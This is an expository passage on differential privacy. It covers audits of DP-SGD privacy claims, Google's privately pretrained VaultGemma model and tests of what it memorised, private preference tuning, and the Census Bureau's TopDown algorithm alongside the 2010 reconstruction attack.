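This method gave a lower limit of 1.8 on ε for CIFAR-10, where the proven ε was 4 and the attacker saw every training step. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. The limit is looser than in the two-run audit, partly because the theorem is exact for randomised response, which is a different mechanism from DP-SGD. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) studies which mechanisms allow a tight result. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) describes one way to get a tighter limit, which again uses the bell-curve shape of the noise.

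### Refuting a published ε

In 2022, Timothy Stevens and colleagues published Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips the signals inside each layer of a network instead of each example's whole gradient. Their code trained a network to 98.9% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the code in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) and said the result beat the state of the art by a factor of 30.

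The auditors took an image of one digit, gave it the wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They then trained 100,000 models on MNIST with this image and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a model had been trained with the image if its loss on the image was below 2.64, which was true of 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of the others. That is a ratio of 28, while the claimed ε = 0.21 allows a ratio of about 1.2. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, using a method that would be wrong in fewer than one in ten billion audits. Training a thousand models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

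The cause was a mistake about sensitivity. The code averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 examples, which divided each example's signal by 4,096 before the code clipped it. The programmers then divided the sensitivity by the batch size again, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. Stevens and his colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise. With the right amount of noise, the network was much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

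Smaller bugs are harder to catch. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues deliberately added some to their own code. In one test, they weakened the noise in a training step, raising its ε from the claimed 1.27 to 1.57. Their audit caught this, but older methods missed the bug even when the true ε was 2.17. In another test, the program could produce only 100 different sets of noise. An official example for JAX, Google's machine learning software, had once reused random numbers in a similar way.

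The refutation of Backpropagation Clipping was decisive because the privacy claim was precise. An ε of 0.21 must hold for every dataset and every added example, so a single image with a checkerboard pattern was a fair test, even if real attackers wouldn't use one. A failed attack would not have confirmed the claim, so the guarantee still depends on the proof.

### Shuffling, and dividing by the wrong number

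Code without ordinary bugs can also differ from the algorithm in the proof. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that each example has the same small chance of being in each batch, independently of the other steps. Programmers often find it easier to shuffle the dataset, split it into batches and go through them in order. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues reported in *How Private Are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) that some programs shuffle the data but give the ε for random sampling.

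Suppose the noise is too weak to hide Alice's gradient. With random sampling, her example may never come up, so an attacker who sees no trace of her can't be sure that she isn't in the data. The reported ε relies on this uncertainty. Shuffling removes it, because her example comes up exactly once in every pass and an attacker who sees no trace of her can rule her out. A model trained with shuffling can still be private, but its true ε may be higher than the reported one, so the developer needs a separate analysis for shuffled batches.

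*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) describes another mismatch. After adding noise to the sum of gradients, most versions of DP-SGD divide the result by the expected batch size, and some divide by the actual batch size. Privacy proofs usually ignore this step because it looks like post-processing, which is harmless as long as it doesn't depend on the private data. But the expected batch size is the dataset size times the sampling rate, so adding Alice's record changes the divisor.

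The change makes all the noise slightly smaller. With 1,000 records, one more record shrinks it by 0.1%, too little to detect in a single number. But an attacker who targets a network with 1.5 million parameters sees 1.5 million noisy numbers per step, enough to measure the size of the noise to within about 0.06%. Random sampling doesn't reduce this leak, because Alice's record changes the expected batch size even in steps that leave her out.

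Wang and her co-authors audited the training steps of four published methods, and all four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. The audits covered only one training step on datasets of four or five pictures, because the computation required grows quickly with the size of the dataset. For all 60,000 pictures of MNIST, they had to rely on calculations, which showed that the guarantee was still weaker than claimed for the three methods that divide by the expected batch size, and close to the claim for the one that divides by the actual size.

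Recent versions of Meta's Opacus library round the expected batch size, which serves as a divisor, down to a whole number. With a sampling rate of 1%, the divisor changes only when the dataset's size reaches a multiple of 100, for example from 59,999 to 60,000. The old guarantee holds for most neighbouring datasets, but the definition covers all of them, so the pairs where the divisor changes determine ε. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), which proposes a kind of debugger for privacy software, also covers this behaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, its audit found an ε of about 2.5 on small datasets where Opacus reported 1.2, and no such gap on large ones.

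A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a fixed divisor that doesn't depend on the data, or by defining neighbouring datasets to have the same size. Ertan and van Dijk, for example, replace the missing person's record with a blank one whose gradient is zero. The finding shows that the usual ε is proven only for code that divides by the same number with and without Alice, not that private training is broken.

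### Choosing ε for a realistic attacker

The audits are also relevant to whether developers should plan for such a strong attacker. In federated learning, an attacker may be able to see every update and insert gradients. Attackers elsewhere are unlikely to have this access, and Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attaxonomy* that the standard attacker is often far too strong to be useful for choosing ε. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) compares the choice to a familiar one in economics, where planning for the worst case is natural when the consequences would be immense, but preparing for the most likely outcome is often better.

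*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the standard definition and works out what it implies for weaker attackers. For one person and δ = 0, the limit on an attacker's belief applies to secrets as well as to membership. Access to the model can multiply the attacker's odds of guessing a secret correctly by at most e^ε, compared with guessing without it. For attacks on many people at once, the framework limits how many the attacker is likely to get right, and it can count near misses as successes.

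The results depend heavily on how easy the secret is to guess. Swanberg and her co-authors asked what ε would keep the attacker's advantage to 5%. The advantage is the share of the attacker's initial chance of failure that the model could remove. For a random nine-digit number, an ε of 17.8 is enough. For the most predictable names in a collection of emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, ε has to be as low as 2.37, and for the most common nine-digit password, 0.25. By the same limit on the odds, an attacker who would guess that password about 18% of the time without the model could guess it up to 38% of the time with a model trained at ε = 1.

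So assuming a realistic attacker doesn't always justify a higher ε. Earlier researchers had trained language models with very large values of ε and found that random numbers planted in the data didn't leak. These calculations explain why, and also show that such tests give little evidence about whether the data of people with common passwords or predictable names would leak.

The limits were close to what the best possible attack could achieve on random secrets, but looser for passwords and names. When Swanberg and her co-authors attacked a real language model, GPT-2, trained on 100 secrets at ε = 10, their attack fell far short of the limit. A better attack might close some of that gap.

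The calculations assume that different people's secrets are independent and that the developer knows how well an attacker could guess. Swanberg and colleagues warn that companies might misuse the calculations to justify weaker protection. They are still safer than a definition that assumes a weak attacker from the start, because if attackers turn out to know more than expected, the developer can repeat the calculation with a higher p, and the trained model's ε still holds.

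### Defences without a proof

Some developers use a defence that seems likely to protect people but has no proof behind it. They test it with membership inference attacks and report the average success rate. Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr criticise this practice in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (2024), because an average over all examples hides the most exposed ones. Suppose an attack is always right for 10 people in 1,000 and no better than a coin flip for the other 990. Its average accuracy is 50.5%, so the defence looks almost perfectly private even though it gives those 10 people no privacy.

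Average scores can mislead even when the developer uses DP-SGD. *LLM-CEG* (Mivule, 2026) proposes adjusting ε until the attacker's average advantage over guessing falls below a chosen threshold. In a small test on made-up medical records, private training reduced this advantage by 71.5%. A proven ε limits the risk for each patient, but we can't tell from this average whether the remaining risk is spread evenly or falls on a few patients.

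Researchers had suggested clipping without noise as an informal defence, since limiting each example's gradient might protect privacy to some extent without the loss of accuracy that noise causes. Nasr and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, and letting the attacker see only the finished models. They found that ε was at least 26.8 with a clipping threshold of 1 and at least 41 with a threshold of 10, close to the 44 that a perfect attack would have shown with that many models. The canaries that leaked most were blank pictures and pictures with the wrong label, the kind of unusual example that hardly affects an average.

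## VaultGemma, a language model trained privately from the start

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of early 2025, the largest models trained with differential privacy had hundreds of millions of parameters. That September, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model in Gemma, its family of models that anyone can download. Google trained VaultGemma with DP-SGD from the first step, so the privacy guarantee covers the web text from which the model learned English.

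### Why language models memorise text

Training a language model raises the probability it gives to each next token in the training text. General patterns are enough to predict most text, but not the digits of a phone number, which the model can learn to predict only by encoding that number in its parameters. Each further copy of the text pushes the parameters in the same direction. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that larger models memorise more and that memorisation grows faster than the number of copies. Models rarely memorise text that appears only a few times in the training data. In one experiment the survey covers, a model trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as much memorised text as one trained without them.

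Researchers usually test for memorisation with 100-token passages from the training data, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes. They give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it produces the other 50.

### The dispute over public pretraining

Developers build most private language models by taking a model already trained on web text without differential privacy and fine-tuning it with DP-SGD on sensitive data such as medical notes. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object to calling the result private, because the guarantee doesn't cover the web text.

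They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on its customers' chat messages with ε = 0.1. A customer called Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model fills in his phone number, fax number, and postal and email addresses. The company can truthfully reply that its privacy guarantee holds, because it covers only the chat messages. Peter's details came from a report to the government in which he had included them years earlier. Peter W. is a real person, though, and GPT-2 does complete his phone number.

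Training data can include text that people never chose to publish. GPT-2's included the transcript of a private online chat about politics, several thousand messages long, whose participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded it. Tramèr and his co-authors argue that even if someone else put the text online, a model does harm by spreading it to people who would never have found it. They compare this to collecting a stranger's scattered personal details and posting them in one place, which does harm even if each detail was already public. Their argument is moral, not legal. They also worry that people who see a "private" model leak their data will stop trusting differential privacy in uses where it does protect them, such as a census.

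Another paper, *Position* (2025), argues that the danger is exaggerated because attackers can rarely extract text that appeared fewer than four times in training. That means fewer people are at risk, but it doesn't help someone whose address appears on dozens of pages.

Other replies concern accuracy. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023) proves that for some natural learning tasks, private training needs public data to reach a given accuracy, though the public data can look quite different from the private data. Leonard Berrada and colleagues pretrained networks on general photographs, fine-tuned them privately on chest X-rays, and came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that public pretraining can help in medicine, but note that nobody ran the same test without pretraining. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable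 Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that pretraining helps most when the public data resemble the private data, which is also when it is hardest to believe that the public data aren't sensitive.

The noise in private fine-tuning does little to erase what a model has already memorised. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and counted the pretraining passages it could still reproduce. With most methods the number often stayed above 460. Prefix tuning, which trains a small set of extra inputs and leaves the model itself unchanged, reduced it to about 430 at ε = 0.1. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also make personal data from pretraining much easier to recover, even when the new training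 data contain no real private records.

*Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) concludes that developers should apply differential privacy to pretraining too. VaultGemma is the largest attempt to do so.

### Half a million sequences per step

Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as its earlier Gemma 2 model. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), Google packed this text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences in all. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. Each sequence therefore had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in a given batch and was used about four times on average.

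The batches had to be this large because of the number of parameters. DP-SGD adds a random number with a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping norm C to each of the billion entries in the gradient sum, so the whole noise vector has a length of about 0.614 · C · √1,000,000,000, or 19,400 times C. Dividing by the batch size reduces this to about 0.04 times C. The average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than C, so with a batch of 1,000, the noise would be about 19 times that maximum length.

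Smaller batches would not have allowed much weaker noise. Over 100,000 steps with batches of 1,000, about 1 in 130 sequences would still be sampled at least once. If the noise were too weak to hide them, the chance of exposure would be far above the promised δ of one in 9 billion.

That δ is slightly larger than one divided by the number of sequences, although the usual advice is to keep it well below that. Exceeding the recommended level matters less with bell-curve noise, because it never produces a completely revealing output.

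The odd batch size comes from the hardware. Google used 2,048 of its own AI chips, each processing four sequences at a time and repeating this 64 times per step, so a step had room for 524,288 sequences. Batches drawn at random vary in size, so the software padded smaller batches and would have dropped sequences from any that were too large. The privacy calculation allows for both, so it matches the sampling that the program used, unlike the calculations for programs that shuffle their data but report the ε for random sampling. Google also defined neighbouring datasets by blanking out a sequence instead of removing it, which avoids the leak through the divisor that Wang and colleagues found in other programs.

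### Small models and a great deal of text

Google used a scaling law to choose these settings because trial and error at full size was impractical. A scaling law is a formula or fitted curve that predicts a model's final loss from its size and the amount of training.

McKenna and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that the loss depends mainly on the number of parameters, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. For VaultGemma this ratio is about 1.2 millionths. The privacy noise usually outweighs the ordinary randomness of picking a batch, so a small batch with very weak noise behaves much like a very large batch with full noise. They trained BERT models, an older type of language model, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, using batches of 1,024 examples and 18 levels of noise as well as none. To predict the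 loss for any training plan, they calculated how much noise its ε required and looked up the loss for the resulting noise-batch ratio.

In these results, private training works best with smaller models trained on far more text. The standard advice for non-private training is about 20 tokens per parameter, but McKenna and colleagues recommend between 1,000 and 100,000 for ε between 1 and 10. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 per parameter. This took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. Under the standard advice, that much computation would suit a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters.

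More computing eventually stops reducing the loss. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the predicted loss levels off at about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. Larger batches help only up to a point, because a batch that contains much of the dataset no longer hides who is in it, and the noise has to grow almost as fast as the batch. To reduce the loss further, a developer needs data from more people or a higher ε.

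Google's team refined the method, for instance by modelling the best step size for each setting instead of choosing from three. They predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%. This is a success for the scaling law, since the earlier experiments had used a different kind of model and batches about 500 times smaller.

### What the noise cost

The technical report compares VaultGemma with GPT-2 and with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. The first two benchmarks in the table test school science, and the next three test common sense. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

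| Benchmark | Random guessing | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 26.5% | 39.8% | 38.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 51.8% | 51.1% | 71.3% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 39.1% | 47.9% | 61.0% |
| PIQA | 50% | 68.0% | 70.5% | 77.4% |
| SocialIQA | 33% | 46.2% | | 49.3% |
| BoolQ | 50% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 68.8% |
| TriviaQA | about 0% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 39.8% |

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, concludes that private training now gives results comparable to those of non-private models from about five years earlier. That seems fair, though VaultGemma does barely better than guessing on the harder science questions. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between it and Gemma 3, which also had a newer design and training method.

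The gap is widest for facts, as one would expect, because a model that hardly depends on any one sequence can't learn a fact that only one sequence contains. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against the real Wikipedia page. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of text but has twice as many parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia pages did not exist when OpenAI trained it. On AI topics, which GPT-2 could hardly know anything about, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and GPT-2 scored 27.7%.

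Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models make false claims about what they haven't learned, rather than leaving it out. In their fine-tuning tests, the noise spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of made-up countries, in 15 passes through the data. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, even 60 was not enough. These thresholds probably don't carry over to VaultGemma, which was trained on far more data in larger batches, but they show how much repetition private training can require.

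### One sequence or seven copies

The protection that VaultGemma's ε provides depends on the unit of privacy, which here is one training sequence. Sinha and McKenna say informally that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model essentially doesn't know it. This is accurate for a secret that is hard to guess. With ε = 2, training on the sequence could raise the chance that the model outputs a random nine-digit number from one in a billion to only about seven in a billion. But if a secret has two equally likely answers, such as whether someone has a certain disease, an attacker's belief could still rise from 50% to 88%.

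The privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences, not to whole documents or people. The software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also drew more often from the better sources, so the same document could enter the training data up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three. According to the technical report, repeated sequences count as separate units under the guarantee.

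The published ε of 2 does not apply to seven copies of a sequence taken together. By the rule for group privacy, the copies have an ε of 14 and a δ of about 10⁻⁴, a million times the published δ. An ε of 14 allows an attacker's odds to grow 1.2 million-fold, which could raise a suspicion from one in a million to about 55%. These values of ε and δ are upper limits, and a calculation designed for this case would probably give lower ones, because the seven copies would rarely land in the same batch.

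The limit of seven also covers only the copies that Google's sampling made. If a hundred websites carry the same news story about Alice, the story is in at least a hundred units. Tramèr and colleagues warned in 2022 that protecting single sentences is not enough unless developers first remove every repeated mention of a secret. Sinha and McKenna agree that protecting each user would be better where it is clear which data belong to whom. Web pages seldom come with that information, and somebody else may have written a page about Alice.

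### No detected memorisation, and then 7.6%

Google prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data. The model never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even when up to 10% of them could differ and still count as a match. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some passages in the same kind of test. Zero matches in a million gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about three in a million.

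In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) looked for the passages that VaultGemma was most likely to have memorised. The passages came from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Each appeared there at least five times, and its first 50 tokens were always followed by the same 50. They excluded passages that merely repeated themselves, which left 14,460. The table shows how many of these the models completed exactly.

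| Model | One attempt | Best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (Meta) | 10.7% | |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | |

VaultGemma's 7.6% is about 1,100 passages. In one case the model received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a code of 40 seemingly random characters, and completed it correctly. The chance of guessing the remaining 20 characters is about one in 10²⁴, so the code must have been in its training data.

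Most of the other completions are weaker evidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows that models can produce exact copies of text they were never trained on, for instance when the prompt reveals the continuation. Some passages may be legal notices or lists that any good model could continue. Diwan and his co-authors also couldn't check which parts of the Pile were in VaultGemma's training data.

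Neither result contradicts the guarantee. It covers one sequence, so it offers little protection for text with many copies, and five copies already bring ε to 10. The Pile is also much smaller than VaultGemma's training data, so a passage with five copies in the Pile may have hundreds in VaultGemma's data. Google's test instead drew passages at random, and most text on the web isn't repeated that often. For the two rates to be consistent, passages like those in the Pile test would have to make up fewer than about 40 in a million of Google's sample. That seems low for a collection full of software licences and website notices, so differences in how the two teams filtered their passages may also explain part of the gap.

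Comparison with other models suggests that the noise reduced even this kind of memorisation by about 30%. Gemma 2 2B is twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models memorise more, but Llama 3.2 is about the same size as VaultGemma and scored almost the same as Gemma 2. However, a private model is worse at predicting text in general, which would lower its score on passages that need no memorisation.

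Diwan and colleagues also tried to extract personal data by giving VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of Sarah is" and searching the web for the answers. Two of the 200 answers matched real people, and one of them correctly named a council employee and their employer. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove VaultGemma memorised anyone's record. An email address made from a common name and a well-known employer will often exist by chance, and the test didn't compare VaultGemma with a model that had never seen the data. The 1% match rate isn't reliable either, because the prompts used only six templates and ten first names. The model always gave its most likely answer, so the 200 prompts could produce at most 60 different answers, and the two matches may be the same answer.

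A guarantee for single sequences does little to protect a person whose contact details appear on many public pages, whether or not this test found such a case.

### Protecting a preference or an answer

In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Amer Sinha of Google still used VaultGemma as his example of private training at production scale (Sinha, 2026). Nobody seems to have released a larger privately pretrained language model since VaultGemma. Some researchers have instead tried to protect less in exchange for fewer drawbacks.

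Differential privacy could also protect the data that companies use to adjust a model after pretraining. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and direct preference optimisation then makes the model more likely to give the chosen answer. A choice between two answers about abortion or immigration can reveal someone's politics. The prompts and answers are often public or written by a machine, so Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protect only the choice. Their neighbouring datasets are identical except that one choice is reversed.

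This makes the task much easier than DP-SGD's. Reversing a choice changes the gradient only along a single line, which anyone can calculate from the prompt and the two answers, so one random number per choice is enough, rather than one per parameter. Suppose ordinary training would move the model 0.4 units towards answer A if Alice chose A, and 0.6 units towards answer B if she chose B. With ε = ln 3, the private method moves it either 0.9 units towards A or 1.1 units towards B. The probability of moving towards A is 3/4 if Alice chose A and 1/4 if she chose B. An attacker who sees the step learns no more about her choice than a coin-flipping survey would reveal. The average step is still the same as in ordinary training, since 3/4 · 0.9 − 1/4 · 1.1 = 0.4 towards A if she chose A, and 3/4 · 1.1 − 1/4 · 0.9 = 0.6 towards B if she chose B.

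Jiang and colleagues used this method on models with up to 32 billion parameters and report no notable loss of quality or speed. These models are much larger than VaultGemma, but the guarantee covers only one yes-or-no fact per example. It does not protect patients who rate answers to their own medical questions, because the private information is in the prompt. Someone who makes a thousand choices also has a much weaker guarantee for all of them together than for each one.

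Another approach protects a model's answers instead of its parameters. DP-SGD is designed to protect against an attacker who has the whole model, but many companies let customers see only the model's output. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) fine-tuned 128 versions of a small GPT-2 model, each on a different half of the private text, and secretly picked one as the real version. For each token, the system adds noise in proportion to how much the 128 versions' predictions disagree. When they all agree, it adds none, because the token reveals nothing about which version is real.

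The system kept 74% of the benefit of fine-tuning. Even after a million tokens, an attacker could tell whether a given record was in the real version's half of the data at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This guarantee, called PAC privacy, differs from differential privacy because it relies on the random choice among the 128 versions and sets the noise by how much their outputs actually differ, whereas differential privacy uses the worst case over all datasets.

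It also allows a leak that people would probably expect a privacy guarantee to prevent. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted a secret string in the data and made sure that the versions trained on the string memorised it. Attackers could not tell whether the real version had been trained on the string, yet the system printed the string about equally often either way.

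## The 2020 US census and the 2026 ban on added noise

The US Census Bureau is legally required to protect privacy, whereas Google could have released VaultGemma without any privacy guarantee. People in the United States have to answer the census, and in return Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Bureau to publish anything that lets a reader identify a particular person's answers. Employees who break this rule can go to prison. The Bureau also has to publish very detailed figures, because states use its counts for every census block to draw electoral districts with equal populations. A census block in a city is usually an ordinary block of houses, but some blocks have only one resident.

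From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping. Before making tables, it picked some households, mostly ones that stood out in their neighbourhood, and exchanged their records with those of households elsewhere. In 2010 the two households in each pair had the same number of adults and children, so every block kept its correct population. If a table showed one Korean family in a block, a reader couldn't be sure that the family lived there. The Bureau kept the share of swapped households secret, so researchers couldn't work out how much swapping had distorted a table or how well it protected anyone.

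### Rebuilding the 2010 records

The 2010 census collected about 1.5 billion confidential data points on 309 million people, and the Bureau published over 150 billion statistics based on them, according to *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023). That is about a hundred statistics per data point. Dinur and Nissim had proved in 2003 that so many overlapping statistics can reveal the underlying records, and Bureau staff decided to try reconstructing records from their own tables.

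*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), the Bureau's full account, explains that Bureau staff used only 34 of the published tables. For each block, a program searched for a list of people, each with a sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not), that would produce exactly the published numbers. The staff then looked for the same people in commercial databases, which contain names, addresses, sexes and ages. If the reconstructed list had one 34-year-old man and the database had a 34-year-old man at an address in that block, they attached his name to the reconstructed race and ethnicity. They then checked the results against the confidential census answers, which an outside attacker couldn't do.

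The table shows the results that the Bureau first announced, in 2019.

| Result | Share of the population | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed record is right about block, sex, age, race and ethnicity | 46% | 142 million |
| The same, but age may be wrong by a year | 71% | 219 million |
| Staff could attach a name | 45% | 138 million |
| Staff could attach a name, and everything was right | 17% | 52 million |

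An attacker with the same commercial data would therefore have correctly identified 38% of the people they named, without knowing which ones. The Bureau later estimated that an attacker whose data on names and ages was as good as the Bureau's could correctly identify 179 million people.

Many of the errors were in age, because most block tables give adults' ages only in bands, such as 30 to 34. When the Bureau compared bands instead of exact ages, the reconstruction was right for 91.8% of the population.

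### How much of it was chance

In 2021 the demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Bureau's reconstruction experiment, like a clinical trial without a control group, didn't show how many matches would occur by chance. A block with a hundred residents is quite likely to include a 34-year-old man, so a made-up record of a 34-year-old man will often match somebody. They filled simulated blocks with people of random age and sex and found that about 53% matched a resident on both. When they also gave everybody the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41% matched on all four characteristics, compared with 46% in the Bureau's reconstruction.

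Another critical paper, *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), takes up an earlier point by Ruggles that most of the reconstruction needs no clever algorithm. The Bureau published tables of sex and age for each race in each block. If the table for Asian residents lists one woman aged 30 to 34, anyone can read her record from it. This makes the Bureau's reconstruction less impressive, but it hardly makes the tables safer, because more people can carry out an attack that needs only arithmetic.

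The Bureau replied in 2023 that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list of residents fits the published tables when ages are grouped into bands. An attacker can prove this from the tables alone, so the reconstruction of those blocks doesn't depend on luck. For 3.4 million people in these blocks whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block, the reconstruction inferred race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy. Always guessing the most common answer would have been wrong for all of them.

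Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the 46% figure is weak evidence of a leak, since guessing does nearly as well. But their guessing works well only for people who resemble their neighbours. As with membership inference on trained models, an average over everybody is a poor guide to the risk for unusual people. The reply establishes a real leak for roughly 1% of the population, far fewer people than the Bureau's first announcements suggested.

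Title 13 makes no exception for facts that neighbours know, and the same attack would work on more sensitive answers, so the leak could matter even though neighbours usually know each other's race. Ruggles, however, told The Center Square, a news service, that the claims about re-identification were "laughably exaggerated". In 2018 the first Trump administration wanted to add a citizenship question to the census. John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist at the time, says in Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* that this plan made the Bureau determined to strengthen its protections.

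### From the nation down to the block

The Bureau had decided in 2017 that its older methods would not protect the next census, as *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) recounts. It had used differential privacy since 2008 for OnTheMap, a map of where people live and work. For the census it built the TopDown Algorithm, whose design it set out in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022). TopDown uses the central model, with the Bureau as the curator.

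For the redistricting data, the first detailed figures to come out, TopDown works as follows.

1. Sort everyone in the country into 2,016 boxes. There is one box for each combination of 8 types of residence, 2 age groups (adults and children), 2 ethnicities and 63 combinations of races.
2. Add noise from a whole-number version of the bell curve to the count in each box, and to broader totals such as the number of adults.
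3. Find the non-negative whole numbers that best fit all these noisy counts.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for each state, with the extra condition that the states add up to the national figures. Then do the same for counties, tracts, block groups and blocks, each time matching the level above.
5. Turn the final boxes into a list of imaginary people, and make the published tables from that list.

The Census Bureau added no noise to the total population of each state, the number of homes in each block, or the number of prisons, dormitories and other shared residences of each type in each block. The Constitution requires the state totals for dividing seats in the House of Representatives, so the noise elsewhere did not affect how many seats each state received.

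Starting from the top makes the figures for large areas more accurate. If the Bureau had added noise only to blocks, the error in the total for a state with 100,000 blocks would be about 316 times the error for a single block, since the sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. TopDown instead adds noise directly to a state's figures, and that noise is tiny compared with the state's population.

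Correcting the noisy counts to be non-negative doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee if the correction uses only noisy figures, because it is post-processing. But it introduces a bias, on average raising small counts and lowering large ones. Suppose a county has 100 people, 90 in a town and one in each of ten hamlets. The noise is zero for the town, +3 for five hamlets and −3 for the other five. The noisy counts are then 90 for the town, 4 for five hamlets and −2 for the rest. The correction raises the negative counts to 0, so the county now adds up to 110. To get back to 100, the program lowers the positive counts by about 1.7 each. After rounding, the town has 88 people instead of 90, and the hamlets have 12 between them instead of 10.

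This matters a lot for the census because at least 98% of its boxes are empty. It has some 16 billion boxes across about 8 million blocks, for only 331 million people.

### An ε of 19.61

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior Bureau officials, chose ε for the redistricting data in June 2021. The total was 19.61, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about homes. The Bureau set δ at one in ten billion, which meets the usual advice on δ because it is about a thirtieth of one divided by the population.

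Adding the two values of ε slightly overstates the total. For bell-curve noise, the Bureau kept its accounts in another unit, ρ (rho), which adds up exactly and converts to ε by the formula

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

The data about people used ρ = 2.56 and the data about homes used ρ = 0.07. The total is ρ = 2.63, which gives an ε of about 18.2.

In theory, both values allow a large loss of privacy. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the inequality allows an attacker's suspicion to grow from one in a million to 99.7%. The 17.14 for people's records allows it to grow to about 97%. These figures are for one person. For a household of four, ε is four times as large, and later census tables added to the total.

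The limit is less alarming for some secrets than for others. It applies to an attacker who knows everybody else's record and nothing about Alice's. If the attacker knows everything except which block of a neighbourhood she lives in, the counts for her county and state are the same whichever block it is, so their share of ε doesn't count. If the attacker wants to know only whether she is Hispanic, some of the noisy totals don't involve ethnicity, so their share doesn't count either.

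Still, a test by the Census Bureau is better evidence than ε that the 2020 census protects privacy. The Bureau repeated its reconstruction attack on 2010 data protected by TopDown, and reported in 2023 that the attack no longer worked. Like the tests used on defences that have no proof, this one covers a single family of attacks. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines says that the Bureau looked for methods that stopped the attack and picked the one that kept the figures most useful. It then set ε to get as much accuracy as it could at an acceptable level of protection.

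Differential privacy let the Bureau publish TopDown's code and the value of ε, whereas publishing the equivalent details of swapping would have helped attackers. Outside researchers could therefore calculate how much noise TopDown added, and many were unhappy with the amount.

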